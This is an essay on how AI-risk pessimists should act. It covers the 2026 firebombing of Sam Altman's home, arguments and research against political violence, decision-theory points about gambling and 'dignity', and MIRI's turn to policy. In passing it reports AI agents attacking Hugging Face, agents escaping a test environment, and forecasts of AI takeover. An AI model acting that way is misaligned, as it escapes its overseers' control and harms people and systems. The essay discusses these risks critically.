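People inside the community have worried for some time that talk of doom might push someone towards violence. *Death and Desperation*, a short forum post responding to Yudkowsky's slogan, expresses a fear that the slogan is making some readers desperate. The community encourages its members to "do something", which usually means safety research, but the post warns that the same phrase can become a call to violence once people think their families are in danger. Its main concern is lonely, anxious or depressed readers who feel they have little to lose and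 might dream of saving humanity.

The poster asked what the community could do and admitted to having no answer. One reader thought the post deserved better than its score of −3 after five votes and upvoted it. The few people who replied suggested directing volatile people towards something productive and giving vulnerable members more support, but did not say how.

Yudkowsky considered this danger in the 2022 post, where a questioner asks whether it is unwise to speak plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation". He answers that he tried for a while not to panic people, and it didn't help. He accepts that some listeners may do harm, but thinks the worlds that survive are ones in which people talked about the problem. When the questioner says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, he replies that he failed to teach them what he knows, and would have warned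 them not to try had he known.

He may be right that silence would be worse. But that doesn't settle what to say to a particular frightened reader, and the 2022 post isn't well designed for one. Its case against unethical acts comes in the middle of a long dialogue, mixed with jokes, after the claim that survival is unattainable.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, which set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to the city to kill Altman, and that after attacking the house he tried to set the company's building on fire. Prosecutors also say he told security guards that he wanted to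 kill everyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that set out his opposition to AI and listed the names and addresses of AI executives. According to court filings quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, the document refers to "our impending extinction" and advocates killing. Its author says that anyone who urges others to commit crimes "must lead by example". If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he apparently meant the attack partly to prove he was sincere.

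The accused man was not an AI risk worker. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he had been active two years earlier on an online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also criticizes the AI companies. According to hearsay from a commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky, PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had both rejected the man's open interest in violence. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told the Associated Press (2026) that the accused man had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI.

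His lawyers said he was having "an acute mental health crisis" and had committed "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), published four days after the attack. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. Both descriptions could be true, since a seriously ill person can still make plans. Courthouse News reports that Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the attacker might be seriously mentally ill but refused bail to protect the public, citing his long preparation. He faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, as well as the federal charges.

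By July, the court had heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, but the defence wasn't seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

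Two other reports are poor evidence that the attack was part of something larger, though they made it look that way. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a young woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout. Her call doesn't show that she knew of any plan. Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that suggests carelessness more than a political motive.

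A single case can't show how often beliefs about AI lead to violence. If the accused man wrote the document, those beliefs played a part in the attack, because they explain the choice of target. Illness may explain why he acted on them when almost everyone else who holds them does not. As the audience for a warning grows, it becomes more likely to include such a person, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If a warning reaches 50 million people and one in 25 million responds by attacking somebody, there will be two attacks, whatever everyone else does.

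### Whether expecting doom commits anyone to violence

After the attack, some critics argued that violence is the logical result of believing that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He thinks some of them also argue that the belief must be false because it could justify violence, which is unacceptable. That is a fallacy, because whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on how people might react to hearing that it is.

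Yudkowsky spends most of the essay attacking the first step. A ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere to achieve anything, since an AI built in Iceland could kill people in California. One person's absence wouldn't stop the work. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Yudkowsky says, its owners would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. By contrast, he says, a campaigner who prevents one coal power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. Stopping 5% of AI research doesn't save 5% of the people, because it only postpones the catastrophe slightly.

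He argues that an act doesn't become effective by being terrible. He asks his critics whether they would conclude that nobody would ever build superintelligence if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters. People respond with blank stares, he reports. His blunter example is a parent whose child has cancer, where killing puppies won't cure the disease, however certain the diagnosis.

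A commenter objected that this comparison wouldn't persuade the people who most needed persuading. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker may believe that an attack would delay it. The criticism is fair, and Yudkowsky also dismisses a small delay too quickly, since a day of life for eight billion people is worth a great deal. His case is better if it includes the harm an attack does to the campaign for a treaty. If a treaty has a 5% chance of saving everybody and an attack makes politicians just wary enough to reduce that to 4.9%, eight million lives are lost in expectation. The attacker has no comparable reason to expect a delay, because the company can appoint a new chief executive within days.

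Some critics turn the inference around and say that pessimists can't really believe in doom, since they would be violent if they did. According to Yudkowsky, a few people who want faster AI progress had been taunting pessimists in this way even before the attack. He tells young readers that people taunt you into a fight when they expect to gain from it. That may be giving the taunters too much credit for strategy, as some may only want to call their opponents hypocrites. But the charge of hypocrisy depends on the assumption that violence would work. In 1945 many people thought that nuclear weapons would spread and that cities would burn, and they didn't prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines. They built a coalition and then a system for limiting the weapons' spread. (A commenter noted that this took Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the comparison is encouraging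 only up to a point.)

Critics have a better argument about Yudkowsky's own proposals. He wants an international treaty whose signatories would, if diplomacy failed, destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He doesn't deny that this is force, but argues that lawful force is predictable and people can avoid it by following the rules, whereas nobody can avoid an unknown man with a firebomb. He says he doesn't want Altman to have to fear "fire in the night", or anything else beyond the law that applies to everyone.

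He also complains that opponents invented a quotation in which he called for "nuking datacenters". A commenter pointed out that he had once, speaking off the cuff, imagined a treaty involving the use of nuclear weapons. Another replied that he had since withdrawn the remark and apologised. He was entitled to object to the invented quotation, but the episode shows how easily people can keep bringing up a vivid hypothetical after the speaker has retracted it.

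Another commenter agreed that predictable force differs from chaotic force, but not that states always use the predictable kind. Governments can be capricious too, and Parliament had some justification for fighting Charles I because he was the one breaking the rules. The commenter thought we should expect people with no recourse to act in self-defence sometimes. That view may have had merit in 1642, but opponents of AI in 2026 have lawful ways to object, even if being ignored is very frustrating. They can publish, sue, strike, vote and lobby, and the proposals for a treaty and for outside inspection of AI companies came from people using such methods.

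Some people claim that harsh criticism of AI companies is dangerous because an unstable person will eventually act on it. In a blog post after the attack, Altman said that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. Yudkowsky thinks the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, but that mental illness is too common for anyone to reasonably demand that they succeed every time. If people had to withhold every warning that a disturbed listener might act on, they could not warn the public about anything serious.

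He is right about that, but a speaker can still choose how to give a warning. Contempt for opponents was associated with openness to violence in the surveys by Tausch and colleagues, so campaigners could keep their forecasts and drop the contempt. Yudkowsky writes in his essay that even Altman should be saved, but he also calls some of the people who goad pessimists "sociopaths". His anger at them for encouraging an attack is understandable, but a reader who remembers the insult and forgets the argument is the kind he was hoping to calm.

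### Research on violent tactics

Yudkowsky writes that, according to statistics, nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with functioning police, but he doesn't give the figures. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Some campaigns may have turned violent because they were already losing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of violence. It is also weak evidence about an attack by one person, because these were mass campaigns to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede.

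Experiments avoid the second problem. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled laboratory studies in which people read news articles about real or invented protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, while violent protest had no reliable effect (−0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12). Another commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who had reviewed the wider literature, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires.

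The claim that violence doesn't help has better support than the claim that it hurts. Studies of real riots have produced conflicting results. Omar Wasow reported in 2020 that violent protests in the 1960s moved white Americans towards the Republicans, while peaceful civil rights protests moved them towards the Democrats. But Enos, Kaufman and Sands found in 2019 that voters in Los Angeles became more liberal on policy after the 1992 riot there.

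Some sceptical commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubted the research on whether violence works. One argued that successful violent groups scare people out of calling them violent and later write the history books, so studies miss their victories. The American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks both won. The commenter also suspected that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. These concerns about bias are reasonable, but they don't provide the missing evidence that violence works.

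The same sceptic mentioned the Weathermen, a violent American group of the 1970s, some of whose members later got university posts. Another commenter replied that the members' later careers don't show that the group got closer to its aims. Others noted that the successful revolutions happened in states without modern police, and that most recent civil wars began when governments shot at peaceful protesters. The sceptic also argued that even when a movement wins by force, power tends to go to whoever is best at using force, and that person may want something quite different from the founders. This risk is especially relevant to a campaign to keep a dangerous technology out of reckless hands.

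None of these studies examined an attack on an executive by someone with no movement behind him. The events of 2026 are only weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the firebombing brought a slowdown closer. The Hugging Face attack, not the firebombing, prompted OpenAI's pause in training and helped prompt Amodei's call for slower progress.

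## How to act carefully while expecting to fail

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research already employed people who knew how to investigate AI systems and whom outsiders were likely to believe. They couldn't have prepared for that attack specifically, but their skill and reputation would have been useful in many other emergencies. Some pessimists think AI risk workers should prepare for good luck in the same general way.

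### Preparing for unexpected help

If no plan anyone can now describe is likely to work, humanity's survival probably depends on something nobody has foreseen. Staking everything on one guess about what that will be has the same problems as planning on any unlikely assumption. Trust, skill, accurate information and reversible decisions would help with many different surprises, so a pessimist should be slow to give them up.

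Suppose that in 2028 an obscure mathematician finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying. Somebody has to understand the method and see why it matters. Company leaders have to believe the person who brings it to them, which they may not if she exaggerated her last three warnings. Engineers need honest records of which models failed earlier tests. The method comes too late for any dangerous model that a company has already released for download, because nobody can recall every copy.

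In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky tells a questioner not to run through the streets wailing about doom, also to keep people able to use an unexpected hope. Outsiders would start to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions, which would make it harder to act on a real chance. A commenter added that people can do useful work on parts of a plan before anyone has the whole plan. For example, electing a president who understands AI risk wouldn't solve alignment, but it would make something like Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb more likely to work.

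### Whether caution is only for the side that is ahead

A hockey team that is losing late in a game should swap its goalie for an extra attacker, and a careful pessimist can look as if she is making the same mistake as coaches who are too timid to do this. But she is also relying on luck, which she expects to come from events she doesn't control, and she has to decide whether that luck is more promising than a gamble of her own.

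Let m be the chance that a favourable surprise arrives in time. Suppose AI risk workers who still have people's trust could turn such a surprise into survival 30% of the time. If they have used up that trust on a desperate gamble that failed, they could do so only 5% of the time. If the gamble itself saves humanity with probability g, it is worth taking only if:

g + (1 − g) × 0.05m > 0.3m

| Chance of a favourable surprise (m) | Survival without the gamble | Survival if the gamble fails | The gamble is worth taking if its chance of working is above |
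|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 2.5% | 12.8% |

The objection is partly right, because extreme pessimism can weaken the case for caution. The less a worker expects a lucky surprise, the less she has to lose by gambling. A gamble with a 1% chance of working is worth taking for someone in the first row but not for someone in the second.

Yudkowsky seems to belong near the first row, since he thinks surprises usually make things harder. His case for caution therefore depends heavily on his other claim, that desperate schemes have almost no chance of working. The two claims fit together, because if everything in this field is ten times less likely to succeed than people think, so is the gamble. Moving from the second row to the first cuts the chance of success a gamble needs from 2.5% to 0.25%, but the same pessimism cuts a 1% gamble to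 0.1%, which still isn't enough. A pessimist can justify gambling only if she believes her own scheme is an exception to the bad luck she expects everywhere else.

Preserving trust also keeps a later gamble available, unless the catastrophe comes first. But trust that nobody ever uses is worthless. A policy analyst who has spent ten years earning a minister's confidence should be willing to risk it by telling him that his favourite AI project is dangerous. She would be using her reputation for the purpose that makes it valuable, whereas lying to him would destroy it.

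### When log odds give the wrong answer

Yudkowsky defines dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. Using this measure usually leads to the same decisions as using plain probability. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a worker who has a single overall estimate will rank her options in the same order on either measure.

The two measures can give different results if she is unsure which model of the world is right and averages the log odds across models. Suppose she thinks two models are equally likely to be right, one that puts the chance of survival at 0.1% and another that puts it at 40%. Project A would help only if the first model is right, and project B only if the second is.

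| | Survival if the gloomy model is right | Survival if the hopeful model is right | Overall chance of survival | Average gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.1% | 40% | 20.05% | None |
| Project A | 0.3% | 40% | 20.15% | 0.79 bits |
| Project B | 0.1% | 45% | 22.55% | 0.15 bits |

Project B adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of survival and project A adds 0.1, yet A adds five times as much dignity when averaged across the two models. A worker who wants people to survive should choose B. She can still use log odds if she first combines the two models into one overall probability. B then adds about 0.22 bits and A about 0.01.

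A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a stranger consequence of averaging log odds. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, which makes it 0.55% overall. An inspection that revealed which figure is right would lower the worker's average log odds by about 0.8 bits, without changing anyone's chance of survival. She would therefore have a reason to avoid the inspection, which conflicts with the post's advice to face reality.

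Someone in the same discussion defended log odds as a short-term rule by comparing it to betting. A gambler with a 51% chance of doubling her stake and a 49% chance of losing it has a favourable bet, but if she stakes everything ten times in a row, there is only about a 0.1% chance that she has any money left. She should bet a small part of her money each time. Similarly, AI risk workers who expect many more opportunities should collect small improvements and avoid bets that could ruin them. The defence assumes that no single large gain will become available, and that people will go back to using plain probability once survival is no longer so unlikely.

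The first commenter replied that anyone who expects all those improvements should already have included them in her forecast. Ten doublings of the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%, so if she is confident that ten are coming, her forecast is far too low.

A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gave a psychological reason for measuring plans in units of dignity. When two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, a person may still be able to tell that one earns four units of dignity and the other three. The commenter admitted that this makes sense only if people are better at judging dignity than at judging which plan makes death less likely. That is plausible when one plan is honest and the other is a fraud, but much less so when a funder is comparing two decent research proposals.

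### Dignity, outs and refusing both

Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's post was about which attitude helps people keep working. Ladish, who prefers "playing to your outs", pointed out that the first results of an internet search for "dying with dignity" are about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He pictures such a patient as peaceful but no longer fighting, and a losing Magic player as careful and engaged. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was bad for him, somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" was good for him, and not very confident that it would suit others.

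One reader doubted that the popularity of Ladish's phrase proved much, because people might like it just for being less depressing and still have no idea what to do next.

AI_WAIFU, the reader who had called Yudkowsky's attitude tantamount to giving up, rejected both resignation and dignity as a goal. If humanity survived, AI_WAIFU didn't want to look back and find that dying well had become the goal. AI_WAIFU also expected to fight harder for a wonderful future than for dignity. The comment continues, "I'm gonna think carefully about my next move," and promises a plan and hard work, so it is less reckless than it may sound. In practice this could be much the same as what Yudkowsky and Ladish recommend.

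Another commenter used an analogy to show the danger of refusing to settle for a lesser goal. Someone decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As evidence grows that it can't be done, he feels the stakes are too high to give up, so he keeps making plans that work only if time travel is possible. He would do better to invent a flying car. The analogy is a good warning about particular research programmes, but nobody has shown that preventing an AI catastrophe is impossible, as building a time machine may be.

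Readers also reported very different reactions to bleak forecasts. One felt relieved and more creative after they stopped pretending that everything would work. A second said this didn't match their experience, and a third said it was true now but hadn't been at other times in their life. A fourth felt more motivated by the thought that their family would die soon, and planned to go into art if the chance of success turned out to be exactly zero. A colleague of Yudkowsky's sensibly concluded that people should try the different attitudes and keep whichever works for them. He thought that people risked losing sight of reality if they rejected dignity and losing motivation if they adopted it.

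### Changing psychology, beliefs or goals

Cleo Nardo lists three ways out in *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*. Of these, Yudkowsky prefers changing one's goal to changing one's beliefs, because one false belief can distort many others. A worker who convinces herself that alignment is easy may then misjudge how fast AI will improve, which companies are careful, and whether she needs a second opinion. If she instead aims to improve the odds, she can keep her beliefs as they are.

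Changing the goal has its own risks, as project A shows. Nardo describes the new goal as wanting "my actions" to increase the log odds. A worker who took that literally might choose to add one bit herself rather than help a colleague add two. Yudkowsky encourages this a little when he jokes that anyone who earns humanity one point of dignity dies with a hundred of their own. A worker can avoid the problem by aiming to improve humanity's odds, whoever gets the credit.

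Nardo thinks people who find the attitude harmful won't use it, and recommends trying it for an hour or two. People would probably notice within an hour if a phrase depressed them, but they would need longer to notice that they had gradually stopped looking for new ideas.

Although Nardo defines hope as involving a change of belief, it can instead be an attitude to the facts, as it is in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an early 2023 essay by a researcher at Anthropic. When a reader asked for the discouraging truths left out of the essay, the researcher replied that a 10% chance of doom seemed less credible than a 90% chance, and that tools for understanding models had at most a 40% chance of being good enough in time to prevent a catastrophe. The researcher still felt optimistic, because there was plenty of useful work to do and the people doing it were good company.

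People with this kind of hope may collect encouraging facts and stop checking them. The essay gives as one reason for hope that if a major company saw something that really scared it, the others would agree to a moratorium. But OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack didn't lead to one, which is evidence against this reason but not against being hopeful in this way.

No published trial compares these frames, so nobody knows which one leads people to do better work. One commenter claimed that among people with accurate beliefs, those with positive attitudes outperform those with negative ones, but cited no study. The experiments on defensive pessimism suggest that the best frame may differ from person to person, since encouragement made some students do worse. A manager would therefore be mistaken to impose any of these frames on a whole team.

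### What to give up in an emergency

In July 2022, three months after Yudkowsky's post, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* about people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. Salamon (2022) argues that how much they should give up depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it.

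Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if the deadline is in five hours, but not if it is in a year. Suppose a researcher can do 40% more work for a year by giving up exercise, friends and enough sleep, and then needs a year off to recover. Her total output will be ahead of a normally working colleague's for about 17 months, then fall behind. If everything will be decided within six months, she is right to push herself. If it will be decided in three years, she will have done less for the cause and had a worse time.

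The second consideration is whether people know what they need, or have what Salamon calls an accurate map. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so working long hours at a dull job may be worth it. An AI risk worker usually doesn't know which of her abilities she will need, so the health, curiosity and wide reading she gives up to work long hours may be worth more than the extra hours.

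Salamon said she wouldn't be too surprised if the most dangerous period came in only a couple of years, or in more than thirty. Some experts now expect danger much sooner than thirty years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano warns that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. Shorter deadlines make sprinting more attractive than it was in 2022, but they weaken Salamon's conclusion only somewhat, because she based it more on the poor maps than on the time left.

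For some tasks, people know what they need to do. An engineer who knows which flaw let a group of AI agents escape their test environment can reasonably work all weekend to fix it. A colleague looking for a new theory of how AI systems form goals would probably gain nothing by working the same hours.

Salamon also describes emergencies that improve people's lives by waking them up. A person who takes AI risk seriously might stop putting off friendships, face a conflict she has been avoiding, or try research that could surprise her instead of research that feels safe. How she lives shows which of the two reactions she is having. The emergency has probably done her good if she exercises, learns new things and has become quicker to see through her own excuses. But if she lives on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in and has no time for a textbook, she is sacrificing her future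 for the present.

Salamon wants the community to have several resources when advanced AI arrives, including well-founded trust in one another's words, the ability to tell the truth when afraid, engineering skill, and practice at finishing projects in groups. A careful pessimist would protect similar resources. She also counts making films and starting cities as useful practice, which may be too generous, since nearly any hobby could qualify and Hana could have used the same reasoning to defend her lie detectors. A worker who says she is building general skills should be able to name one she didn't have a year ago.

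Salamon is least sure how to justify her view that people shouldn't give up romance or children because of AI risk. She suspects from experience that people who put aside their deepest personal goals find it harder to care about anything. She offers no data, but waiting too long to have children is hard to undo, which is a reason to be careful whatever one expects from AI.

One reader of the essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive. In a fire there is only one thing to do, so nobody has to weigh difficult choices or feel responsible for everything else. This may be part of the appeal of believing that everything depends on the next six months.

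### MIRI turns to policy and public argument

MIRI's change of strategy is probably the best-known case of pessimists acting boldly without breaking the law or misleading anyone about their aims. The organisation had already changed direction several times. It began in 2000 as an effort to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed".

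MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it made policy its first priority, with public communication to support it and a smaller role for research. It aimed for a worldwide halt, which its governance team later set out in a proposed treaty. In the strategy update that explained the change, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like this seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI's leaders knew of seemed even less likely to.

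Part of the reason was that, after the release of ChatGPT, MIRI found that the public and policymakers took arguments about extinction more seriously than it had expected. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had written that the problem wasn't primarily a matter of getting people to listen. MIRI could take advantage of the change because it had spent two decades thinking about the subject and had never hidden its views. The bad news was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected.

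In psychologists' terms, MIRI largely disengaged from one plan while keeping the goal. If governments won't halt AI development now, its fallback is for them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. An off switch would be useful in many futures, including some in which MIRI is wrong about how dangerous AI is.

In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares says the United States and China should treat advanced chips like nuclear material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. He doesn't expect to have decades to negotiate, but says countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis. He also says the title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't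 a claim of certainty. He compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff: a tree might catch it on the way down, but the passengers should stop the bus before they argue about the exact odds.

### Results and critics

MIRI has attracted attention. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) presented MIRI's concerns to a Senate forum in November of that year. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the forum by asking participants for their p(doom). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book was an instant bestseller and that Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January.

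By June 2026, MIRI could also report that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had ended a public debate by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence. MIRI had also started a daily news service about AI, which covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction to try to reach people who don't yet worry about extinction. But when Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum on the subject in April, he said that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat."

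Politicians became more interested in September. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Alex Sobel, a British MP, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced similar legislation in America. Miotti runs ControlAI, another nonprofit, which had been sharing a draft bill with congressional offices. He says Coxon's warning made lawmakers pay attention, and doesn't mention MIRI. MIRI connects the new public conversation with Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the incidents with rogue AIs.

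So MIRI can't show how much of this would have happened without it. Its earlier work may have made people more willing to believe Coxon, or his warning might have spread just as widely if MIRI had stayed in research. No government has agreed to a halt, and Trump has refused even to slow down. MIRI has made its proposal better known, but it is too early to say that it has reduced the risk.

People who share MIRI's fear disagree about what governments should do. Miotti thinks only slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover is about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now to gain time to develop the means to stop later. He also explains in his lectures why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. His view fits well with MIRI's off switch, though MIRI would prefer to use it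 at once.

MIRI's change of strategy had critics from the start. In a note in the strategy update, one dissenter argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run and that regulators most needed technical work on safety standards. A commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research. The size of the field shows no obvious sign of this discouragement. The field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 and still had more than half its workers in technical research, though it might have grown even faster if MIRI had not changed its strategy.

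Other critics think MIRI's case is out of date. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk magazine, objected that Yudkowsky had formed his views before deep learning and reached the same conclusions about a completely different technology. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on how powerful AI would be built, only on how hard it would be to give it the right goals. That is a fair account of the argument, but it makes Collier's complaint harder to dismiss, because outsiders will reasonably ask what would change the forecast if a major change in the technology didn't.

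Possible donors have asked a similar question about MIRI's projects. One asked which had succeeded and how the staff could tell. The same employee, speaking only for himself, said the book felt like a clear success. He also thought an ambitious research push around 2020 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. He may be right, since a good bet can fail. But he admitted he had no comparison that would help an outsider judge MIRI's next projects. MIRI could make them easier to judge by saying now what it expects its campaign to achieve by the end of 2028, and which results would lead it to try something else.
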